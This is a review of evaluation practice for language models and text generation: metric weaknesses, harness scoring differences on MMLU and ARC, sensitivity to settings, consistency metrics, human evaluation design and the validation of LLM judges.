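If the reference for a medical summary is "The patient should not take aspirin", the output "The patient should take aspirin" gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.91, while "Aspirin must be avoided" gets 0.20, though only the second is safe. Metrics that compare meaning would probably give the second output a higher score, but they may still score the first too highly. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, point out that these metrics can represent a sentence and its negation as similar.

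Their review is a good guide to the current state of the field. They recommend overlap metrics for short factual texts, metrics that compare meaning where paraphrase is likely, and LLM judges for complex texts if the cost is acceptable. No type of metric works best everywhere, and LLM judges have weaknesses such as sensitivity to prompt wording.

Studies disagree about how well metrics match human judgements. Among those that Oliva and colleagues review, one found ROUGE-1 to be the weakest variant for news summaries, another found it best on a different dataset, and a third favoured ROUGE-3 for summaries of scientific articles. These results needn't conflict, since the texts, references and human judges all differed, but they mean that a correlation from one dataset is weak support for using the metric on another. The review doesn't describe a systematic search, so it shows that such disagreements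 exist but not how common they are.

Several of the studies conclude that overlap metrics are better at identifying bad systems than at ranking good ones. Once systems write as well as the people who wrote the references, or better, a lower score may just mean that a system used different words. In one study from 2022, people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of other systems, while the reference-based metrics ranked them lower. Better references help to some extent. When another team replaced the original reference summaries with ones by freelance writers, ROUGE-L more closely matched human ratings of faithfulness to the article.

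Overlap scores are hardest to justify when they are meant to show that a text is useful. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts the practical usefulness of summaries, and that it had done so poorly in a student project. In medicine, *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) compared metrics with human assessments of summaries of several research papers. In many cases, the metrics tended to rank the systems in the opposite order to the human annotators.

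Overlap metrics are still defensible for some purposes. If a system extracts a date or a company's name, there is usually one right answer and little room for paraphrase. When a team changes one component of its own translation system, a clear drop in BLEU is a useful warning, since the old and new versions probably phrase things in similar ways. Overlap metrics are also good at catching the empty and wrong-language outputs that COMET scores too highly. For open-ended writing, or for comparing very different systems, the author should have evidence from the same kind of text that the metric agrees with human judgement.

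### Whether more metrics help

Every metric has weaknesses, so it helps to report several whose weaknesses differ. COMET can give a high score to a good paraphrase that chrF scores low, and chrF can reveal a translation into the wrong language. For a classifier, accuracy measures success at the test set's class frequencies, and macro recall indicates how the classifier might do if those frequencies changed. Recall for each class is even more informative when there are only a few classes.

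Adding ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L to BLEU contributes much less. All four would give the dangerous sentence about aspirin the higher score, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. A long list of metrics also gives authors more chances to find one on which their system wins. Schmidtová and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners described pressure to report every available metric, even when they weren't sure what they wanted to measure. They advise authors to state what each metric is meant to assess and how the metrics complement one another, and to drop those that neither agree with human judgement nor measure a specific quality.

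Choosing a main metric before seeing the results prevents the worst of this selection, but it doesn't help when two equally justified metrics disagree. Opitz would then accept more than one winner, or average a small set of metrics if the organisers must name a single best system. Most research papers don't need to force a ranking. If one system has better accuracy and another has better macro recall, readers can choose between them based on the classes they expect to encounter.

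A metric also becomes less trustworthy when developers optimise a system for it. Some translation systems generate many candidates and keep the one that COMET or a similar metric scores highest, so a high COMET score partly results from the selection. Zouhar and colleagues mention a system that led on all the automatic metrics at WMT 2024 but did less well with human judges. They ask developers to disclose this kind of selection and to build systems with several metrics that aren't closely related. A metric that wasn't used to build the system is better evidence than the one used for selection, but the two may share biases if they were trained on the same human ratings.

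## Running a language model on a benchmark

A general language model outputs only probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), whereas a classifier built for one task outputs a label that a program can compare directly with the correct one. To test a language model on a benchmark, someone has to decide how to present each question as a prompt and how to get an answer from the output. An evaluation harness has defaults for these decisions, and two harnesses can have different defaults for the same benchmark.

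### One question, four ways to mark it

Take an invented question from a science test:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. helium
Answer:
```

The harness first builds the prompt. It may write "Q:" instead of "Question:", label the options "(A)" instead of "A.", or add an opening line that names the subject. It often also inserts worked examples, which are other questions followed by their correct answers. A "5-shot" score comes from prompts with five worked examples. The examples show the model what form of answer to give, but a careless choice of examples could also bias it towards one letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses examples picked by hand, partly to avoid sets in which four of the five answers are A.

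The harness then needs an answer to mark. Here are four ways to get one, with invented probabilities for a single model:

| What the harness looks at | Model's output | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable of the four letters | A 20%, B 30%, C 5%, D 2% | Right |
| The first word the model writes | "The" 35%, "B" 30% | Wrong |
| The probability of each answer's text | oxygen 10%, carbon dioxide 7.2% | Wrong |
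| The same, adjusted for length | oxygen −2.30, carbon dioxide −1.32 | Right |

In the last two rows, the harness leaves the options out of the prompt and calculates how likely the model is to continue with each one. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, so 8% for "carbon" and then 90% for "dioxide" gives 7.2%. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. Dividing by tokens, the one-token answer with a probability of 10% scores ln(0.10) = −2.30 and "carbon dioxide" scores ln(0.072)/2 = −1.32, so the harness picks "carbon dioxide".

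Correcting for answer length can also introduce errors. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 50% and "yes" 40%. Dividing the logarithms by the number of characters gives −0.35 for "no" and −0.31 for "yes", so the less likely answer is selected because it has an extra letter. Gu and colleagues noticed this effect in BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, and used no normalisation there. For some other benchmarks, they divided an answer's probability by the probability it would have without the question. Otherwise "whirlpool bath" could score lower than "bathtub" because it is a rarer phrase.

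### Finding the answer in generated text

Scoring by probability works only if the evaluator can see the probabilities. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that many companies' APIs don't provide them. Evaluators then have to let the model write freely and use a script to extract the answer. A script that searches for "Answer: B" will miss "It's carbon dioxide, so B". This favours models that write in the expected format.

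Extraction errors can be large. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that compared fully automatic marking with marking in which people resolved the problem cases. The results differed by more than 10% on many tasks. Automatic marking was reliable on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, but not on SQuAD 2.0, where the answers are phrases from a passage. On general knowledge questions, part of the gap came from the answer key, which may lack a synonym or be out of date.

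Laskar and colleagues reviewed the whole process of evaluating language models and found missing details at each step. They reproduce figures for the 212 ChatGPT papers that Balloccu and colleagues examined: 90.6% made their prompts available, 53.3% released code and 29.3% gave the model version. A reader of these papers can therefore usually see what the model was asked, but often can't see how the researchers extracted its answers. (The review also says that most studies don't release their extraction scripts, but supports this with examples, not a count.)

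Conflicting results are hard to explain when papers leave out evaluation settings. On SAMSum, a dataset for summarising conversations, one team found that adding a length limit to the prompt lowered scores, while another found that it raised them. Without all the settings, a reader can't tell whether the length limit caused the difference.

### Three scores for one model on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, than in Meta's own paper. For Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, staff ran several models through three implementations of MMLU. One was the original code from the benchmark's creators, another was part of Stanford's HELM project, and the third was the harness behind the leaderboard,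 from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower in the EleutherAI harness and fell behind Falcon 40B. All three implementations used the same questions and the same five worked examples. But the original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM required the model to write the correct letter, and the harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

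Hugging Face did not test the wording and the scoring separately, so it is unclear from its figures how much each contributed. The scoring is probably the main cause, because the weakest models' scores moved in the opposite direction from the other models' scores. GPT-NeoX scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when it had to choose a letter, and higher when the harness scored whole answers.

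Other tests support this explanation. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when they scored the text of the answers, but 26.5% when the model had to choose a letter. It could often pick out the right answer but hadn't learned to give it as a letter. Gu and colleagues tracked one model's letter-based MMLU score and found that it stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Strong models show the opposite pattern. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on the harder ARC-Challenge with letters, but only 69.0% with answer text.

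The answer format can change how large an improvement appears. On ARC-Challenge, the Open LLM Leaderboard scored the text of each answer, while Meta scored the answer letters. Llama 3 8B got 60.2% on the leaderboard and the older Llama 2 13B got 59.4%, which suggests that they are about equal. On Meta's model card, the scores are 78.6% and 67.6%. Both sources used 25 worked examples, so both could describe their results as "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

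The maintainers of the EleutherAI harness changed its MMLU code to match the original implementation, so an MMLU score from the harness is ambiguous without a version number. The leaderboard moved to harder benchmarks in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models were reaching human level on MMLU and that some showed signs of contamination. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

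### How much the wording matters

Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's score. According to Gu and colleagues, a 2023 study of prompt formatting by Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the formatting and worked examples could change accuracy on a task by up to 80%. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that rewording the instruction can also change models' rankings, and called for testing with several prompts.

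The usual effect may be smaller than extreme cases suggest. When Gu and colleagues made modest changes to their own prompts, such as replacing "Answer" with "Correct answer" or using different but equally careful worked examples, scores moved by less than 3 points. They tested five models on three benchmarks with 1,000 or fewer questions each, so some of that movement could be chance. Their prompts were all natural and their examples well balanced, so evaluators can probably avoid the largest effects by not using strange formats.

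Newer models may be even less sensitive to wording. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested nine models on survey questions. Eight gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, and the ninth did so about 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for people. The order of the answer options still mattered for some models. Reversing it on a question about interest in politics changed how often a model chose a given answer by about 0.3 percentage points for an OpenAI model, 0.5 for a Qwen model and 10.6 for a Mistral model. Survey questions ask for opinions, so this is only indirect evidence about benchmarks with right answers. A model might answer an easy opinion question consistently and still be sensitive to the wording of a hard problem.

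### Reasoning gains that disappeared

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives the settings more chances to affect the result. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models on mathematics, changing one setting at a time. The effects were largest on the smaller tests, such as AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, where each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score.

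| Setting | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens) | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p (how many unlikely tokens it may pick from) | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points |
| Harness: lighteval or evalchemy | 0 for one model, 4.5 for another |

The paper's text describes the last effect as generally 1 to 2 points, which doesn't match either model's result. Each harness score averages only three runs, so the 4.5-point difference could partly be luck.

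Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-ran published models with the same hardware and software, ten times each on the small tests. Several teams had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. One team had reported gains of 10–15% for its Open-RS models. In the re-run, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than the original model's 28.7%. Two other models did better on AIME 2024, but their gains mostly did not carry over to the 2025 problems, which suggests their developers had fitted them too closely to the older test.

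Some improvements remained. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0%, and models trained on worked solutions from stronger models also kept clear gains. The experiment is therefore good evidence against particular claims but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The models were also small and from early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for today's leading systems.

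Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the best temperature and top-p for each model to make comparisons fair. But Laskar and colleagues warn that researchers may choose such settings on the test set, which inflates scores. An evaluator can keep the comparison fair without inflating scores by choosing the settings on separate tuning questions, with the same number of trials for each model.

### Reasoning effort, tools and agent software

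Evaluators of current models often have to choose how much reasoning to allow, and the benefit of more reasoning depends on the task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The maximum output length also matters, because a model that reaches it before answering gets no credit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering this limit reduced scores, and the papers they compared had used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A paper that reports "high" reasoning effort should therefore also report the output limit.

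Tools can change what a benchmark measures, as a calculator does with GSM8K. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools. The software around the model controls which tools it has, how much of its earlier work it can see and when it must stop. Two teams that run the same model in different agent software are therefore evaluating different systems.

Kelly and colleagues left out tools and agent software so that their results would reflect the model alone. This is the right choice for comparing models, but a company planning to buy a coding agent should test the complete agent. In either case, the report should include the software and its version, the tools, and any limit on steps or cost.

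### Right once or right every time

The number of attempts per question is another setting, and two common metrics score repeated attempts differently. *Pass@4* is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in four tries, while *Pass^4* is the share it answers correctly all four times.

Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time on a single try. The first always fails the same 3% of questions, so its pass@4 (at least one of four tries is right) and pass^4 (all four are right) are also 97%. The second has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, so its pass@4 is almost 100% and its pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or 89%. A single run can't distinguish the first model's fixed gap in ability from the second's unreliability on every question.

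Kelly and colleagues measured this difference with 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and all five solved every family at least once. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and the questions in a family. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 80.1 points for the least consistent model.

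Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. The 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in ordinary use. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the result less informative about language tasks.

*EarthRecord* (2026) gives a similar picture for agents that answer questions about satellite images. Each model answered 226 questions three times, and the published counts give these averages:

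| Model | Single run | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 scores 3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on single runs, but GPT-6.1 Sol got one more question right on all three runs than Sonnet 5.5 did. The smaller models' scores drop far more when a question counts only if all three runs are right.

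An average score can stay steady when individual answers change, because new errors may cancel out new successes. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of agents that search for civic information, models answered the same 410 questions three times. A model's best and worst scores differed by only 2.2 points on average. The average may be enough for someone choosing between models, but anyone automating a task that has to work every time also needs the consistency score.

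### Shared software and shared rules

Several projects try to make language model scores comparable, and they leave different amounts of freedom to the user.

The EleutherAI harness can run any benchmark on any model. It has a default set-up for each benchmark, which users can change by editing a configuration file. It can save the model's individual answers, and it estimates statistical error by default. The maintainers choose a default prompt by looking first for a procedure that model developers agree on, then for an official implementation, and then for agreement among evaluators. If none of these exists, they pick one of the common versions.

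Biderman and colleagues give practical reasons for putting developers first. Developers are hard to persuade, often don't let outsiders test their models, and are the first to learn how to evaluate new ones. But developers also benefit from high scores, and Biderman and colleagues write that evaluations serve as advertisements. A default that developers agree on is therefore good for matching published scores, but it isn't necessarily the best test.

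The HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) team chooses the benchmarks and tests all the models with standard prompts, leaving fewer decisions to the user. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and promises to publish every prompt and prediction so that readers can see exactly what the team did. Gu and colleagues object that the team doesn't always explain its choices, which gives other researchers little reason to adopt them.

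OLMES is an evaluation standard that sets out written rules and the reasons for each one. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and fixes the prompts, the worked examples, the sample of questions and the length normalisation. It tests each model on every benchmark in two formats, one using answer letters and one using the answer text, and uses the better score. This makes it fair to compare a weak model that can't yet use letters with a strong one that can. When the two scores are close, taking the better one slightly favours luck. The 2024 version covers neither generated answers nor chat models, so it omits much of what people now evaluate.

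Inspect, an open-source framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, is better suited to agents. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset, a "solver" that prompts the model or runs the agent, and a scorer. This makes the agent software an explicit part of a test that others can rerun. Users choose the solver themselves, so two teams can both use Inspect and still get scores that are not comparable.

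| Project | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI harness | A default set-up for each benchmark | Choice of benchmarks, changes to the defaults |
| HELM | Benchmarks and prompts for its published results | What developers do in their own reports |
| OLMES | Every step for ten multiple-choice tests | Generated answers, chat models, agents |
| Inspect | The structure of an evaluation | Prompts, tools, agent software and scoring |

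Even careful standards can disagree about how to calculate a score. Biderman and colleagues say that the correct MMLU score is the average over all questions, as in the official code, and that the choice of averaging method can change results by several points. OLMES instead averages the scores of the 57 subjects, so that small subjects count as much as large ones, and Gu and colleagues found that this usually makes little difference. Both methods are reasonable, but a paper has to state which one it used. A shared format for results would make these differences easier to find, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes one that stores the exact input and model settings with each answer.

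### Whether every model should get the same prompt

One argument against a single prompt is that it may suit some models better than others. When Biderman and colleagues switched ARC-Challenge from answer text to answer letters, Mistral 7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4% and Falcon 7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. A standard that allowed only letters would have made Falcon appear to be guessing. Developers can also train for a fixed prompt. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned models to match the separators in the Open LLM Leaderboard's prompts, which can raise a score without making the model more capable. Serious users will also adapt the prompt to their model.

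Gu and colleagues reply that a standard shouldn't accommodate a model that can handle only one style of answer label. They want the standard to encourage developers to build models that respond well to any reasonable prompt. Letting each team choose its own prompts creates a worse problem, because a developer could try 50 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's. Laskar and colleagues found that even in official reports, companies often don't explain why they chose a particular prompt.

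The reply is convincing for small changes in wording, which matter little if the prompts are sensible, but not for changes of format, which can determine whether a model scores above chance. OLMES handles this well by testing every model in the same two formats. Evaluators can apply the same idea to newer systems by running each model with its own chat template (the markers that separate instructions from replies) and trying the same number of prompts on each, using tuning questions. If two models then score within a few points of each other, running both with several paraphrases will show whether the lead depends on the wording.

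## Judging outputs with people and with language models

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer right or wrong, but a summary or a chat reply can be good in many ways. Researchers therefore ask people or language models to judge such texts. They also usually check automatic metrics and LLM judges against human judgements, so weaknesses in how they collect those judgements affect these methods too.

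Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, already reported little agreement on how to evaluate NLG systems and especially wide variation in human evaluation. Their longer article, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), set out the steps of a study and recommended practices drawn from statistics and the behavioural sciences.

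Several years later, most papers still leave out much of their evaluation design. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer texts, and checked each for 20 details of that design. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

| Detail | Papers | Detail | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality criteria | 98% | Code or picture of the rating interface | 28% |
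| Number of items judged | 85% | Earlier work cited for the criteria | 26% |
| Number of annotators | 77% | Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Any annotator characteristics | 71% | Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Reason for the criteria or method | 52% | Number of items used to measure agreement | 17% |
| Guidelines for annotators | 52% | Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% | Ethics review | 11% |
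| Recruitment platform | 35% | Standard error or similar | 10% |
| Treatment of disagreement | 30% | Filtering of ratings | 6% |
| Payment | 29% | Power analysis | 0% |

Authors usually give the details that take a few words, such as the number of annotators. They often report that three people rated 170 outputs for coherence, but in about half of the papers they don't report what those people were told to look for. When Mei and colleagues used a language model to extend the analysis to 1,891 papers, they saw little change in reporting between 2023 and 2025.

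### Designing a human evaluation

A study needs a quality criterion and a question that conveys it to the raters. If raters score summaries of medicine leaflets for "completeness" without guidance, one may expect every side effect and another only the serious ones. Guidelines with examples reduce this kind of disagreement, but raters also learn from them to see the text as the researcher does. This is useful for finding errors, but a short, neutral question may work better when the researcher wants to know which reply ordinary users prefer. In both cases, readers need the exact wording to know what the ratings mean.

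Researchers must also choose what form the judges' answers take. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2021 survey by van der Lee and colleagues found scoring to be the most common method. Recent practice is more mixed. Among the papers Mei and colleagues read, 26% used yes/no judgements, 22% pairwise choices, 22% Likert scales (whose points have labels such as "strongly agree"), 21% other numerical scales, 13% categories and 3% rankings. Some papers used more than one.

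A rater choosing between two texts doesn't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means, and can prefer one even if both would have received a 4. But a pairwise choice doesn't show whether both texts are bad. The number of judgements also grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 judgements per input, while scoring the systems individually takes ten.

Scores show the level of quality but depend on raters' habits. If a generous rater sees only system A's outputs and a strict one sees only system B's, A will probably score higher even if the systems are equally good. Having every rater judge all the systems on the same inputs removes most of this problem. A yes/no question suits a clear-cut property, such as whether a summary contains a false statement, but it treats a summary with one false statement the same as one with five. Counting errors preserves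 that difference but takes longer and requires rules for where one error ends and another begins.

The right judges depend on the claim. A doctor can notice a dangerous omission in a medical summary that a patient would miss, but a patient can better judge whether the summary is understandable. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity strongly disagreed with annotators who were not. Of the papers Mei and colleagues examined that described their annotators, 50% used people they called experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. Authors are convenient and know the task well, but they may recognise their own system's outputs and want it to win. They should at least judge without knowing which system wrote each text.

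Among papers that report the number of annotators, the most common number is three (32%), followed by two (20%). A third annotator allows a majority decision on yes/no questions, but little in these papers suggests that authors chose the number for a statistical reason. "Three annotators" can mean that all three rated every item or that they divided the items among themselves. The number of items ranges from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170.

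With a budget of 300 ratings, a team could collect three ratings for each of 100 outputs, each from a different person, or one rating for each of 300 outputs. The larger sample covers more kinds of input, which usually helps in comparing systems, but the team can't use it to measure agreement between raters. A compromise is to have three people rate the same 50 outputs and collect one rating for each of another 150. A power analysis, which the next section explains, can help the team decide whether 300 ratings are enough.

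Researchers can check the quality of ratings before the study, by training raters and running a pilot, or during it, by including texts that are obviously good or bad. Only 22% of papers describe doing either, and 6% describe filtering the ratings afterwards. Researchers need to fix the rule for filtering in advance, because otherwise they could look at the results and then remove raters who disliked their system as "careless". Mei and colleagues also count keeping only the items on which all annotators agree as a quality procedure. This produces clean labels, but it discards the difficult items and makes the evaluation look more certain than it was.

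Raters will still disagree. Of the papers that explain what they did about it, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had the raters reach a consensus. Each method loses something:

- A majority vote treats a 2–1 decision like a 3–0 decision.
- An average gives a text rated 1 and 5 the same score as a text rated 3 twice, though the first divided its readers and the second didn't.
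- Discussion can correct a misreading, but a confident rater may simply persuade the others. Researchers should measure agreement before it starts.

An agreement score doesn't show why raters disagree. They may differ about whether a joke is offensive because the instructions are vague or because they have different views. Better instructions can fix the first problem, but a real difference in views is part of the result, and a single "correct" label would hide it. Publishing the individual ratings lets readers examine both possibilities.

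### Mistakes in running a study, and a form for describing one

A well-designed study can still go wrong when someone runs it. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in every experiment selected for a coordinated effort to repeat published work. Some teams had loaded the wrong system outputs, others had excluded participants or responses without a clear rule, and others had published numbers that didn't match their data. Such mistakes are hard to detect from a paper, and Thomson and colleagues leave open how widespread they are. They recommend more piloting and testing, better coding practices, and preregistration, which means publishing the design before collecting ratings.

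Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, provide a form for recording such a design, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. It has five parts:

1. Where to find the paper and its materials, and whom to contact.
2. What the evaluated systems take as input, what they produce, and in which languages.
3. How the researchers chose the outputs and the raters, and how they ran the study. This part covers training, payment, quality checks, the interface, and whether any raters were authors or people the authors knew.
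4. What each quality criterion means and how raters judged it.
5. Ethics approval, personal data and any impact assessments.

The full form has 41 questions that researchers answer once and another 21 that they answer for each criterion. A study of three criteria, such as fluency, coherence and accuracy, therefore needs 104 answers, although many are multiple choice and some are just contact details.

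In the fourth part, researchers copy the question that raters saw for each criterion, along with any definition they received, and match the criterion to a standard name, such as one from QCET. They give the size and values of the scale, how they combined the ratings, and any significance tests. They also report agreement between raters and, separately, how consistently the same rater judges the same item twice.

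The form makes omissions visible. Belz and Thomson state that every study should include a power analysis, and researchers who didn't do one have to enter "N/A". An online version flags blank fields and exports the completed form as an appendix for the paper. Belz and Thomson want researchers to complete the form before the study and then change the design only if they have to, for example because they lose a rater. This would expose some of the flaws that Thomson and colleagues found, such as exclusions decided during the study. It wouldn't reveal that a script had loaded the wrong file, and readers need the outputs and ratings to find errors of that kind.

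Belz and Thomson admit that the datasheet takes time to complete, especially on first use. Mei and colleagues suggest a lighter minimum of one paragraph covering the annotators, their training, the items, the agreement and the analysis, with the guidelines and interface in an appendix. A paper can include both, with the paragraph in the main text and the datasheet in an appendix.

### The growth of LLM judges

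A prompt for an LLM judge looks much like instructions for a human rater. Gao and colleagues divide such prompts into the role the model should play, the task, the criterion, the texts to judge, and the answer format. An LLM judge can score a text, choose between two, rank several, answer yes or no, or mark individual errors. Unlike BLEU, it can also explain its judgment.

In the 3,334 NLG papers that Yang and colleagues analysed, the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%.

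Papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include a human evaluation, after accounting for year, conference and the four main tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the growing use of judges doesn't mean they are replacing people. This conclusion is fair for individual papers but less certain for the field as a whole. Researchers who use a judge probably tend to work on open-ended text, where human evaluation is most useful, and some of them might have used people more if judges hadn't been available. Mei and colleagues found that a fifth of the papers with an LLM judge used it on criteria that no person assessed.

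The older metrics are still widely used. About 95% of the papers Yang and colleagues examined used automatic metrics. BLEU was still the most common in translation in 2025, with COMET second, and ROUGE and BERTScore dominated summarisation. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and attribute part of it to older datasets that supply only one reference for each input.

Authors also usually don't say what a metric is supposed to measure. Two annotators checked 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers and found a stated criterion for only 21% to 36% of them. Only 6% of the papers stated one for every metric. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49), so these figures are approximate.

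Yang and colleagues then looked at which metrics and criteria appeared in the same papers. In work on dialogue and summarisation, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR (another metric based on matching words) tended to appear with the same general criteria, including fluency, coherence and relevance. FactCC, which checks whether a summary is factually consistent, appeared almost only with factual truth. These pairings are weaker evidence than the manual check, because a paper that reports BLEU and human ratings of fluency may not have used BLEU to measure fluency. But they do suggest that authors often choose popular metrics and popular criteria separately.

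Most papers that use an LLM judge don't check it against people. Of the 679 papers with a judge, 246 had no human evaluation. Another 179 had one but didn't compare its results with the judge's, although about three quarters of these used people and the judge for at least one of the same criteria. The remaining 254 papers, or 37%, made the comparison. Yang and colleagues also express this as under 8% of all NLG papers, but that total includes thousands of papers with no judge to check.

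A paper without its own comparison isn't necessarily at fault, since an earlier study may have tested the same judge on similar texts with the same criterion. But *LLJ Cards* warns that researchers often assume an earlier validation carries over to new tasks. It is also unclear whether these comparisons are becoming more common. Mei and colleagues describe growing use of people to check judges, but in their data the share of papers using both people and language models for the same criteria rose from 4% at EMNLP 2023 to 30% at EMNLP 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. A language model labeled the papers with 76% accuracy on this question, so part of the swing could be error.

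### When judges agree with people

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They gave 11 language models the items from 20 datasets that people had already rated, with the original instructions where available. For ratings on a scale, they measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people put the texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For categories, they used Cohen's kappa. They also estimated how well a single human rater matched the group's combined ratings.

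| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations from 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Chat replies (Topical Chat) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o matched the group better than a single rater typically did on recipes, but its agreement on safety was worse than chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety and toxicity partly to the models' built-in restrictions, since some models refused to answer or gave explanations instead of ratings. The researchers replaced unusable answers with random ones, which would pull a score towards zero but can't easily explain a score well below zero.

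The best judge also changed with the task. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation (0.50), but on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, it scored 0.35 and the open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B scored 0.54. Asking the models to reason first, giving them examples, or rewording the prompt did not consistently improve the results.

The models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more on human-written texts than on machine-written ones. Both findings are a concern because evaluators often want a substitute for expert judges of machine-written text. But the datasets compared also differ in task, so a harder task could explain some of the gap. Bavaresco and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The variation between tasks is still a good reason to test any judge on the task at hand.

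Published papers also report uneven agreement between judges and human ratings. Yang and colleagues had people extract comparisons from 70 papers that had checked a judge. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with wide variation. A judge may therefore be good enough to pick the better of two systems overall but poor at explaining why it is better.

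### Whether the judge measures the right thing

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing their validity. They examine four assumptions behind this adoption: that LLM judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can be used at large scale, and save money. Their literature review is selective, so it is better evidence that problems exist than of how common they are.

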